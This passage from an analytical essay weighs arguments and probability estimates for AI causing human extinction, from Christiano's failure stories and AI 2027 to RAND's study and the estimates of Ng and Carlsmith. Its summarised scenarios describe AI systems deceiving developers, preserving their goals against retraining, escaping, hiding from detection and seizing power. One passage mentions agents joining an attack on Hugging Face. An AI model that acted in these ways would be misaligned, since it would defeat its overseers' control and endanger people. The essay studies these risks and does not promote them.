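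People are also bad at judging how detail affects probability. Two claims together can never be more probable than either alone, and judging them to be is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated it by describing an imaginary woman, Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares deeply about discrimination. The great majority of their subjects thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail made the claim less probable, but it seemed more likely because the detail matched Linda's description.

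The two psychologists found the same mistake in forecasts. In April 1982 they asked one group of Canadian students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. The average estimate was 2.2 per cent for the flood alone and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood together, because the students could picture an earthquake as the cause.

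Experts made the error too. That July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 per cent on average. The other group estimated the chance of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47 per cent on average, more than three times as high, although the two events together had to be less likely than the break alone.

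In his essay *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky advises asking how we know each detail of a prediction. If someone describes a future war that begins when China breaks an arms control agreement, for example, he asks how they know it will be China. His reluctance to describe exactly how AI would kill everyone is at least consistent with this advice.

The effect can also mislead sceptics. According to Tversky and Kahneman, judging probabilities by telling stories makes people overestimate the chance that a series of likely steps will all happen, as when a plan succeeds, and underestimate the chance of an outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. So a reader who finds a flaw in a gripping story about a rogue AI may forget the other things that could go wrong.

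A writer still needs to describe at least one way extinction could happen. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for showing that an outcome is feasible, and Ng's claim that he sees no plausible path to extinction is partly about feasibility. A worried researcher can answer that claim with one example, as long as they admit that events will probably unfold differently.

### Patches and secrets

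Suppose someone publishes an account in which an AI system escapes through a flaw in a particular program, and the program's makers then fix the flaw. Critics can correctly say that AI will not escape in that way, but the fix is weak evidence that the next system couldn't escape, because when one flaw is fixed, attackers usually look for another.

Other details are dangerous to publish. An account of an engineered plague detailed enough to convince a sceptical biologist would have to specify which pathogen to use, how to make it and how to get past vaccines. A terrorist would want the same information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a danger that comes from spreading true information an *information hazard*. Someone who believes that AI makes such weapons easier to build has an obvious reason not to publish these details.

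The objection to both points is that they can be used to defend weak arguments as easily as strong ones. Anyone can claim to know a method too dangerous to reveal, and outsiders can't tell whether the claim is true. The point about patches can also be used to avoid criticism. Suppose a writer suggests that AI could kill everyone with swarms of microscopic machines, and a critic explains why such machines are implausible. The writer can reply that the argument never depended on that method. That may be true, but readers are right to become suspicious if every example is defended this way.

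Secrecy is also needed for only part of an account, such as the recipe for a pathogen. A writer can explain in public how the AI system came to have its goal, why its developers failed to notice, how it obtained money and help, and why people on remote islands would die too, mostly without helping anyone make a weapon.

The dangerous parts of a detailed account could be handled the way computer security engineers already handle flaws, which they report privately to the people who can fix them before publishing the details. Governments could ask biologists with security clearance to examine a secret account and publish only their verdict. Ng's proposal that public agencies write realistic scenarios and estimate their likelihood would suit this arrangement well.

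### Catastrophes without a decisive event

Some researchers cannot point to a decisive event, such as the release of a virus, when asked how AI would kill everyone, because the harm they fear would build up slowly. In their view, many smaller harms could weaken governments and economies over years, until a shock that people would once have survived does permanent damage. In another scenario, called gradual disempowerment, people slowly hand over their work and decisions to AI systems until they have little influence left.

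A slow process can still have a mechanism. Scientists can explain how erosion ruins farmland without naming the day a farm failed. An account of a slow AI catastrophe should likewise identify which losses add up and what stops people from reversing them. The second is often harder to explain, because a slow decline gives people years to notice the problem.

Most slow scenarios also end with people powerless but alive. To answer Ng, they need a further step that leads to extinction, such as machines using up the farmland, water or oxygen people need to live.

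### What researchers said about their own accounts

In August 2020, three years before Ng reported his interviews, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations which scenarios worried them, and 75 replied. They published the results in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Respondents were to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios, with a further option for anything else:

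- a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world;
- many systems that developers have accidentally trained to seek influence fail catastrophically;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future;
- developments in AI make a war between humans catastrophic;
- someone deliberately misuses AI.

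The specialists' median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 per cent. Their median for "other scenarios" was higher, at 20 per cent, and most of those they described had no public write-up.

Individual answers varied widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 89 per cent of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10 per cent or less. The median respondent rated their confidence in their answers at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die). The scenario of a single hostile system had received by far the most scrutiny, yet 69 per cent of respondents said they now thought it less likely than when they entered the field.

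The survey is useful as history, but it cannot show how likely a catastrophe is, because it asked respondents to assume one. Its definition of existential catastrophe also included outcomes that people survive, and even a nuclear war that a well-designed AI could have prevented. One of its authors told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The respondents worked on AI risk, so they were more likely than most researchers to take it seriously, and they answered more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Still, Ng could have cited their answers to support much of his complaint about them.

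In an online question session in 2021, someone asked Paul Christiano why so few researchers had written concrete accounts of how AI leads to catastrophe. He thought that anything concrete was "almost certainly wrong", which pushed people towards vaguer stories. He said that a good account takes a long time to write, and a reader with the right background will still find an obvious mistake. This is demoralising, especially if others then use the mistake to dismiss the author's whole view. He added that many of the people most interested in the future expected AI to improve so fast that there was less to describe. It also wasn't clear to him what anyone would do with such a story, although it might help sceptics.

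Christiano offered these reasons as guesses, and he distinguished concrete stories from threat models, which he thought might be more common. His reasons are mostly about effort and embarrassment, which would discourage people from writing about a real danger as much as an imaginary one. The shortage of stories in 2021 was therefore weaker evidence against extinction than Ng's objection requires. The same reasons suggest that researchers could have produced better accounts with more work.

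*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives a better reason for writing such stories, which is that a remedy for one scenario can make another worse. Restricting access to the most capable models might keep them from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power among the governments and companies that still had access. Spreading the technology widely has the opposite effects. A government that knows only that "AI might kill everyone" cannot tell which of these policies would reduce the danger.

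## Written scenarios, and the step from takeover to extinction

When Jacob Coxon's resignation made the news in September 2026, Axios tried to explain how AI might kill everyone. The explainer lists weapons that AI could help people make, attacks on infrastructure, and rogue systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown. Like the list that Dan Hendrycks gave reporters in 2023, it does not explain how the last people would die.

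Longer accounts have to explain why an AI system pursues the wrong goal, how it gains power, why people fail to stop it and why nobody survives. Most cover the early steps at length and the last one only briefly.

### Many failures and no villain

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) is an early attempt at a written scenario. It describes two failures, both less dramatic than a malicious system surprising its makers and quickly defeating everyone, an outcome he did not expect.

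In one scenario, described by Christiano, people train AI systems to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes, so a system it rewards for lowering the count may discourage people from reporting crimes. Human officials already do similar things, but someone usually notices and changes the target. Christiano worried that AI systems would become so good at improving the figures, and so important to companies and governments, that people could no longer work out what was going wrong or do much about it.

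In the other scenario, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence, because influence is useful for almost any task. They behave well as long as good behaviour keeps them in use. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster makes some of them fail, the failures spread, and people who have come to depend on the systems cannot recover.

Christiano explains the start of each failure well. His account of the loss of control is plausible but general, since he doesn't name a company, a date or a particular safeguard that fails. He calls one failure "going out with a whimper" and the other "going out with a bang", but he doesn't say whether anyone would be left alive at the end.

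His readers have filled the gap in very different ways. One critic put the chance that the two failures together would end in an existential catastrophe at less than one in a thousand. The critic argued that AI systems working for different owners would have different goals and so would check one another. An AI journalist, for example, would have reason to expose an AI chief executive whose factory was poisoning people. The critic also noted that some people on remote islands and in the Amazon barely use modern technology, so its breakdown would be unlikely to kill them. Another reader put the chance of extinction in the same scenario at about 90 per cent, arguing that powerful systems would change the world without caring about people, much as people have wiped out other species without planning to.

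The disagreement came partly from different assumptions about how capable the systems were. The critic later conceded that most readers had more powerful systems in mind. If two careful readers can reach probabilities of under 0.1 per cent and 90 per cent from the same scenario, its author has left out something important.

### Takeover by a single system

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published a much more detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research, with each generation of systems helping to build the next. By September 2027 the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any of its staff, and the staff find signs that it is deceiving them. With a Chinese rival only months behind, a committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

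AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the committee slows the work down, its experts build systems that are easier to understand, and humanity survives, although a small group of people ends up with enormous power. In the other, work continues, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals rather than the company's. The successor wins the trust of officials, obtains robots and factories, and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. Around 2030, because people are in the way of its industry, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

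Much of the story is specific. It has actors and dates, and the authors published separate forecasts of computing power and research speed to support it. The barriers fail for reasons a reader can judge, above all the committee's fear of losing a race. The authors also give the system a motive for killing people and account for the survivors.

The scenario depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that automated research would compress years of progress into months. The second is that a system trained in this way would end up with goals its developers did not intend, and would keep them. The authors defend both, but they cannot observe either in a system that doesn't exist. The document is very long but covers extinction in only a few sentences. It is vaguest after Agent-4's successor arrives, because from then on the system succeeds mainly by being better than people at everything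 it tries.

Early in 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. Measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the pace in the story, and most of the other predictions were on course. At that pace, the events the story sets in September 2027 would happen around the end of 2028, if nothing else changed. This is a respectable record, and it partly answers Marc Andreessen's complaint that such arguments are untestable. But the grades apply only to the early steps, and a company's revenue in 2025 can't show what a system far more capable than people would do with a robot factory.

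Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In it, a company called Galvanic trains a system called Sable, which reasons in an internal form its developers cannot read. Galvanic gives Sable a vast amount of computing power for one night to work on hard mathematical problems. That night, Sable works out that further training would change its goals, and it finds a way to keep them. Copies of it later escape, obtain money and recruit people to work for them.

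Sable still needs people to run the power stations and factories, so it does not attack at once. It causes a pandemic that leaves governments dependent on AI for treatment and labour, and robots gradually replace the workers who have died. When industry can run without people, Sable makes itself far more intelligent, and its growing industry leaves the Earth uninhabitable.

The middle of this story is its strongest part. Yudkowsky and Soares explain how a system without a body could get money and help, and why it would hide for so long. They assume the goal that drives Sable, having argued for it elsewhere in the book. The final technologies are vague because a much more intelligent system invents them. They say real events would go differently.

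Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, shares many of the authors' fears, but in his 2025 review on Astral Codex Ten he disliked that the plot depends on an invented technique that suddenly makes Sable much more capable. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine Asterisk that year, thought the authors relied on a sudden leap in ability without arguing for it properly. The leap matters to her because if AI improves gradually, people can study the failures of weaker systems before they face a stronger one.

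The complaint is fair, and it weakens the book's claim that humanity will get only one attempt. It matters less to the claim that extinction is possible, because *AI 2027* reaches a similar ending more gradually. A reader who doesn't believe what Sable achieves in one night still has to explain where its developers would have stopped Agent-4. But both stories assume that someone builds a very capable misaligned system, so they are not independent evidence.

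### A separate argument for every step

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set out, instead of a story, the order in which things would have to go wrong: an AI system or its users start something hazardous, it has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, the result is a catastrophe for civilisation, survivors cannot preserve or rebuild what they need, and humanity reaches a permanent ending. They argue that each transition needs its own evidence. Proof that an AI agent can break into a power company, for example, supports only the beginning of the sequence.

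Sienicki and Sienicki take the spread of failures as an example. Electricity supports communications, communications support deliveries, and deliveries support hospitals. Researchers have modeled linked networks in which a failure in one brings down the other, and the pair is more fragile than either network alone. Sienicki and Sienicki accept these results but point out that anyone applying them to real power grids must first find out how the grids depend on each other and which backups would still work.

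They also divide existential catastrophe into three permanent endings: extinction, the loss of the capacity for a viable civilisation, and the loss of human influence over the future, which gradual disempowerment could bring about without any disaster. To add up the risk, let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, let *E* be any of the permanent endings, and let *Q* be the probability that humanity avoids them all once *C* has happened. Then

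P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

Suppose that *C* has a probability of 10 per cent and that one such catastrophe in five is permanent, so *Q* is 80 per cent. The risk through catastrophe is 2 per cent. Then suppose that better emergency services prevent most of the catastrophes that people would have recovered from anyway. *C* falls to 4 per cent, but 40 per cent of the remaining catastrophes are permanent. The risk has fallen to 1.6 per cent, even though *Q* has dropped to 60 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the chances of recovery would wrongly think that the emergency services had made things worse, a mistake that Sienicki and Sienicki warn about.

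The analysis is deliberately abstract. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate no probability of extinction and call their sequences illustrative. On the scale of specificity, it describes a pathway and its barriers but lacks the evidence needed to make the pathway credible. It is useful mainly for finding what other accounts leave out. Christiano's essay argues well for the first transition but stops before the last. *AI 2027* covers every transition, but moves from evidence near the beginning to invention near the end.

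The step from takeover to extinction is demanding. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate nearly everyone in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time. No event in recorded history has come close to meeting these conditions.

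### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, examined the step from takeover to extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. They were sceptical because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to wipe out. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity, which a single convincing scenario would disprove.

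The study's design favoured the other side in one respect. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that the team assumed an AI system would try to kill everyone, and asked only whether it could succeed by exploiting nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. The team did not count a collapse of society as extinction.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave some people alive. The RAND team thought AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons in three ways: a government gives it a part in launch decisions, it deceives the people who make those decisions, or it gains unauthorised control of the weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, people live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone. Fires in the most combustible places would put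 less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and the warheads could not contaminate all the world's farmland.

Disease was harder to dismiss, although even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave far more than the few thousand survivors Vermeer thinks the species needs. To leave fewer than 4,000 of about eight billion people, it would have to kill all but one in two million. The team judged that someone could probably design pathogens that killed nearly everyone they infected. The main barrier is that communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the attacker would have to reach every one of them.

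Vermeer's article calls a pandemic a "plausible extinction threat". In the passage of the report that The Sociable quotes, the team is slightly more cautious, saying it could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out. That caution seems right, since so much depends on what isolated groups would do and whether anyone could find them.

The most surprising result came from the climate case, where enough of certain industrial gases would leave people no habitable place. These gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move as far as the poles. In the report, Vermeer and his colleagues called the gas scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear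 how AI would be instrumental. A person or government with enough factories and secrecy could release these gases without AI, so the scenario shows that people could make the Earth uninhabitable, but not that AI makes this more likely.

From the three cases the team drew up four things that an AI system would need before it could cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
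- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to escape detection for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it have died.

A system that killed most of humanity in a month would soon lose its electricity and still have to deal with the survivors. This is why Sable waits for the robots.

Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard for AI to achieve, but that it would not be absurd to say it could happen. He considers it plausible that someone will create a system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. Andrew Ng, by contrast, told the Senate that he saw no plausible path to extinction. The RAND team started with a view close to Ng's, did roughly what Ng had asked others to do, and ended up less certain.

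Their reasoning also allows for indirect routes to extinction. Several threats together might kill everyone even if none would alone, because one could reach people another had missed. A small population that had lost its industry would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could come long after an attack that left enough people to rebuild.

### Seizing power without killing everyone

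The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, published a reply about a month later. One of its objections was that RAND's team considered only three threats and gave no reason why a very capable system would confine itself to them. The objection is correct, so the study cannot show that extinction is impossible. But it is the weaker part of the reply, because the Observatory offered no fourth threat that anyone could examine.

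The stronger part is that takeover could come before extinction. People who seize power seldom kill everyone first. They show enough strength to stop the others resisting. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. Taking control would therefore be much easier for an AI system than killing eight billion people at once, and the system might also hire people, spread false stories or steal money. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

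A takeover would meet or ease every requirement on RAND's list except the objective. A system in control would already command the physical systems and would have little need to hide. It could let people go on maintaining the power stations for as long as it needed to build machines to replace them. Scattered communities would be much less of an obstacle if it had a century to find them.

The Dutch case supports the argument about power better than the argument about extinction. After the surrender, the occupiers murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews, while most other inhabitants survived the war. Control made extermination possible, and the occupiers' aims determined whom they killed. The occupation ended after five years because armies from outside defeated Germany, but there would be no outside armies if an AI system controlled the whole world.

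The example also doesn't show that an AI system could easily obtain a surrender. The Dutch had been fighting a much stronger army for four days, and they knew who was demanding that they stop. An AI system would first need some equivalent of that army. The Observatory's reply therefore makes extinction easier to explain only once the takeover has been explained, and "by any means" on its own is as vague as the answers that frustrated Ng.

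The reply still points to a gap in the RAND study. Vermeer's team asked whether AI could kill everyone starting from today's world, but many signatories of the Statement on AI Risk fear that AI will take over first.

### Why a system in control might kill people, or might not

People control the lives of most large animals on Earth and have not killed them all, so an AI takeover does not by itself imply human extinction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power, other than through honest trade with people. He guesses that if this happened, about half of the people then living would die, on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25 per cent.

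Greenblatt considers three reasons why people would die. The most important is that a system with a large industrial programme might kill people without any hostility, by using up the Earth's materials, energy or habitable surface. Killing people might also help a system to win or keep power. Finally, a system might have a goal that involves killing people or doing something equally bad to them, perhaps because people featured so heavily in its training. He thinks this last possibility is unlikely.

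| Reason for the deaths | Greenblatt's estimate of deaths | His estimate of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| A goal that involves killing people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| Taking or keeping power | about a quarter of people die, on average | 5% |

The figure for taking and keeping power applies only if industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. The combined chance of extinction is about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die. This adds about a quarter of humanity to the expected deaths, bringing the total to about half.

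Greenblatt argues that a system that cared about people only very slightly might still keep them alive, because it would give up so little by doing so. He thinks this would probably delay the system's industry by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. The loss would be well under one billionth of all the resources in space that the system could eventually reach. The system might not spare the Earth, though, and Greenblatt mentions the possibility that the oceans boil while people live on in a shelter.

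He puts the chance that a system would have at least this slight motivation at about 85 per cent. The motivation might come from training, or from the system expecting to meet aliens one day who cared about human survival and would reward the system for it. Even then, he sees a 20 per cent chance that slight motivation would not be enough, because the system is impatient, is racing against other AI systems, or never gets round to such a minor matter. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68 per cent, which he rounds to 70. After allowing for the chance that the system cares much more, and the chance that it doesn't want rapid industrial growth, he lowers the risk of mass death from this cause to about 25 per cent.

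Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort", and the figures are personal guesses. The figure that matters by far the most is the 85 per cent chance that the system would care at least slightly about people. One commenter who liked the reasoning could not honestly put that chance above 10 to 15 per cent, arguing that training good enough to give a system genuine concern for living people would also have prevented a takeover. Replacing 85 per cent with 12, and keeping the 20 per cent chance of failure, reduces the share of takeovers in which slight motivation saves people from about 70 per cent to about 10. No experiment available today could decide between the two estimates.

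The argument that sparing people would take few resources also applies only to industrial expansion. It holds for a system that has nothing to fear from people, but sparing them could be risky for one that has not yet secured its position. *But why would the AI kill us?* asks why such a system would leave clever antagonists behind it, and points out that people could build another AI to compete with it. Greenblatt accepts that weaker systems would have more reason to kill, since they would find it harder to be sure of winning any other way. He also thinks that a system might spare people because it still needed human allies. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that a takeover had closer to a 50 per cent than a 99 per cent chance of causing billions of deaths.

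Vermeer's team and Greenblatt disagree about whether extinction requires intent. In its RAND report, Vermeer's team treats extinction as implausible unless someone deliberately seeks it, and lists that objective first among its four requirements. More than half of Greenblatt's 25 per cent comes from industrial expansion, in which nobody is seeking extinction. Each may be right about a different situation. Today, people would notice if an industry was making the Earth uninhabitable and would try to stop it. After a takeover, they would still notice, but by definition they would have no power to stop it.

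### Whether some people would survive

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin replied to Greenblatt that he expects either few deaths or nearly total extermination, and that outcomes in between are unlikely. He argues that people would fight rather than wait passively while a machine boiled the oceans. If they won early, few would die, and if they lost, the system would have good reason to remove the threat entirely. He adds that societies resist harm fairly well until their defences fail, and then losses rise very quickly, as when hospitals fill up in a pandemic or an army protecting civilians is defeated.

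He compares this to airline accidents. Nobody dies in the great majority of them, and everybody dies in roughly half of the fatal ones, because few combinations of speed and angle produce an impact that kills only some of the passengers. The comparison is weak because passengers share one cabin and suffer the same impact, while people live on every continent, and RAND's team found this dispersal to be the main obstacle to killing everyone. Levin's point about defences is better, since hospitals, power grids and armies depend on one another and could fail together. But it is more convincing as an explanation of why billions might die than of why a few thousand people on distant islands would.

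Levin estimates a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1 per cent of people, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent, and a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. He says this means that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. The 29 per cent is not an estimate of extinction alone, because it includes outcomes in which a remnant survives. The 89 per cent also seems to count only takeovers that kill more than 1 per cent of people. If half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, the calculation is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, which is 89 per cent. This leaves out takeovers in which hardly anyone dies, the kind the Existential Risk Observatory described, because they fall within the 63 per cent.

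Greenblatt and Levin agree that their dispute should make little difference to what people do now. If AI systems held all the power, humanity would have lost control of its future even if everyone lived, and much the same work might prevent either outcome. A sceptic who accepts that takeover is possible but doubts that it would lead to extinction has therefore conceded most of what worried the signatories. On Greenblatt's figures, the sceptic would be right about extinction in three takeovers out of four.

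## Probability estimates built from separate steps

Greenblatt's 25 per cent applies only after a takeover. An estimate of the overall chance of extinction must also include the probability that a takeover happens. The usual method is to divide the path to extinction into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Ng recommended this method to the Senate and worked through an example.

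### Ng's one in ten million

Ng's example covers the next hundred years and has three steps:

- One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 0.1 per cent).
- Other leading AI systems fail to spot it and raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1 per cent).
- The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, perhaps through access to nuclear weapons or by manipulating the people who control them (less than 1 per cent).

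Multiplying 0.001 by 0.01 by 0.01 gives one in ten million. Ng points out that at that rate, AI would be expected to wipe out humanity about once in a billion years.

He briefly justifies each figure by saying that today's systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm, that companies and universities are getting better at identifying AI risks, and that making the Earth uninhabitable would be very hard even for a future AI. He calls the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, so it would be unfair to treat one in ten million as his forecast. But he is confident that the number is tiny.

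The figure for a system going rogue has the weakest support. It has to cover every leading system built over a century, but the reason given for it concerns the systems of 2023. If developers built a hundred systems and each independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of going rogue, the chance that at least one did would be about 9.5 per cent.

### Carlsmith's five per cent

Two years before Ng's statement, Joe Carlsmith used the same method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and got a very different answer. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, a date he chose because many of his readers could expect to live to see it. Each figure in the middle column assumes all the premises above it are true.

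| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best people at tasks such as research or strategy. | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
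| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and optimistic and pessimistic values for the premises gave about 1 and about 40 per cent. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it. In May 2022 he raised the total to over 10 per cent. A reader in late 2026 who considers the first two premises nearly certain but keeps his 2021 estimates for the other four would get 9.9 per cent, without being any more pessimistic than he was about making AI safe.

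Carlsmith estimates a 5.4 per cent chance that humans lose power to AI, but most people might survive that. Multiplying his estimate by Greenblatt's 25 per cent for extinction after a takeover gives about a 1.4 per cent chance of extinction. That is roughly 135,000 times Ng's figure, even though Ng's covers twice as much time.

Carlsmith's and Ng's steps don't line up exactly, but they show roughly where the difference arises. Carlsmith puts the chance of misaligned systems doing enormous damage at 14 per cent, while Ng puts the chance of a system going rogue at 0.1 per cent, which accounts for a factor of about 135. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from what happens next. Ng gives a rogue system one chance in 10,000 of getting past the other AI systems and acquiring the means to kill everyone, while Carlsmith's and Greenblatt's figures together imply one chance in ten of extinction. The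 estimates therefore differ more over whether anyone could stop such a system than over whether one will appear.

### What multiplication requires

For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The rule is a theorem, but it is hard to apply because it requires working out what else would be true if the earlier steps had already happened.

In Ng's example, a leading system has gone rogue, which he gave less than one chance in a thousand. The most likely explanation might be a flaw in how developers train AI, and other leading systems could then have the same flaw. They would be less likely to raise the alarm and might even help, as about 700 agents did when they joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Those agents all came from one company, so the case is weaker evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.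 But 1 per cent looks too low if training has already failed once.

The same applies to the last step. A rogue system that every other leading system has missed or failed to stop probably either hides very well or has a lot of help, and both would make it easier to acquire a weapon. Ng justifies his figures by describing the world as it was in 2023, and he doesn't explain how they would change if the earlier steps had come true. Carlsmith, by contrast, writes that once he assumes that safe systems are much harder to build and that the incentives to build AI are strong, the probability of failures costing trillions "goes up a lot".

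Multiplying the steps also gives the probability of only one route to extinction. Ng's example leaves out extinction caused by a system that isn't among the most advanced, or by a person who uses AI to make a biological weapon. He discusses the weapon separately, and most of the biologists he consulted thought it would be hard to make even with AI, but he doesn't estimate its probability. The total chance of extinction would include these routes, so one in ten million would be a minimum even if all three of his figures were right. Carlsmith treats his own total as a minimum for the same reason, and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit his premises.

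### When the factors themselves are uncertain

Nobody knows the right figure for any of these steps, and how an analyst handles that uncertainty can affect the result more than the figures do. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and the analyst thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent. If the analyst summarises each step by its geometric mean, the square root of 0.01 × 0.5, or about 7.1 per cent, multiplying the three together gives 0.035 per cent. Using the ordinary average of 25.5 per cent instead gives 1.7 per cent, nearly fifty times as much.

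Both results come from the same beliefs. If the three uncertainties are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations of high and low values. In four of them, the overall risk is 0.005 per cent or less. In one, every step has a probability of 50 per cent, so the overall risk is 12.5 per cent, and this combination contributes 94 per cent of the average. The geometric mean reflects a typical case and is little affected by the worst one.

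The overall probability of the catastrophe is the average of its possible probabilities, even if the typical one is reassuringly low. For example, if a pill is equally likely to be harmless or to kill one in ten of the people who take it, a person who takes it has a 5 per cent chance of dying.

But multiplying the averages is correct only if the uncertainties are independent. Suppose that all three steps depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether developers can reliably shape an AI system's goals, so that the probabilities are either all high or all low. The risk is then equally likely to be 12.5 per cent or one in a million, which averages 6.25 per cent, even though the analyst's beliefs about each individual step have not changed.

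If someone accepts Ng's 0.1 per cent for a system going rogue and is 90 per cent sure he is right about the other two steps, but would put each of those at 50 per cent if he is wrong, the overall risk becomes about one in 40,000. That is some 250 times his overall estimate, and almost all of it comes from the 10 per cent chance that he is wrong.

Alex Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* puts more weight on the typical case. Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but says that "means are misleading" when the steps are this uncertain, and prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent. In the comments on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, a reader thought Bates was far too confident that geometric means were the right choice, and Bates agreed that there was also a reasonable argument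 for simple averages. The typical case is still worth knowing, because if most of the danger lies in a minority of possible worlds, research that shows whether we are in one of them would be very valuable.

### Errors in both directions

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, says people should not make estimates like these at all. His example is again Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each and arrived at about 2 per cent. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

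Yudkowsky thinks such forecasts go wrong in three ways. People don't adjust the later probabilities enough for the earlier stages having succeeded, they forget other possible routes to the same result, and they prefer middling probabilities because a figure like 90 per cent feels overconfident. Someone who never gives a stage much more than 50 per cent can make almost anything look improbable by adding more stages.

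Two of these problems apply to Ng. His later figures take too little account of the earlier steps, and he leaves out some routes. The third, a small result produced by multiplying many middling guesses, does not apply, because he uses only three steps and his figures are extreme. The preference for middling guesses is more of a danger for Carlsmith, who has six premises with probabilities between 40 and 95 per cent. He tested for it by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits this is a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

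Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of reviving frozen bodies an "egregious example". Kaufman replied that he had adjusted each probability for the earlier ones and had left out alternative routes because he found them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. His request is reasonable, since one surprising election can't show that a method is generally wrong.

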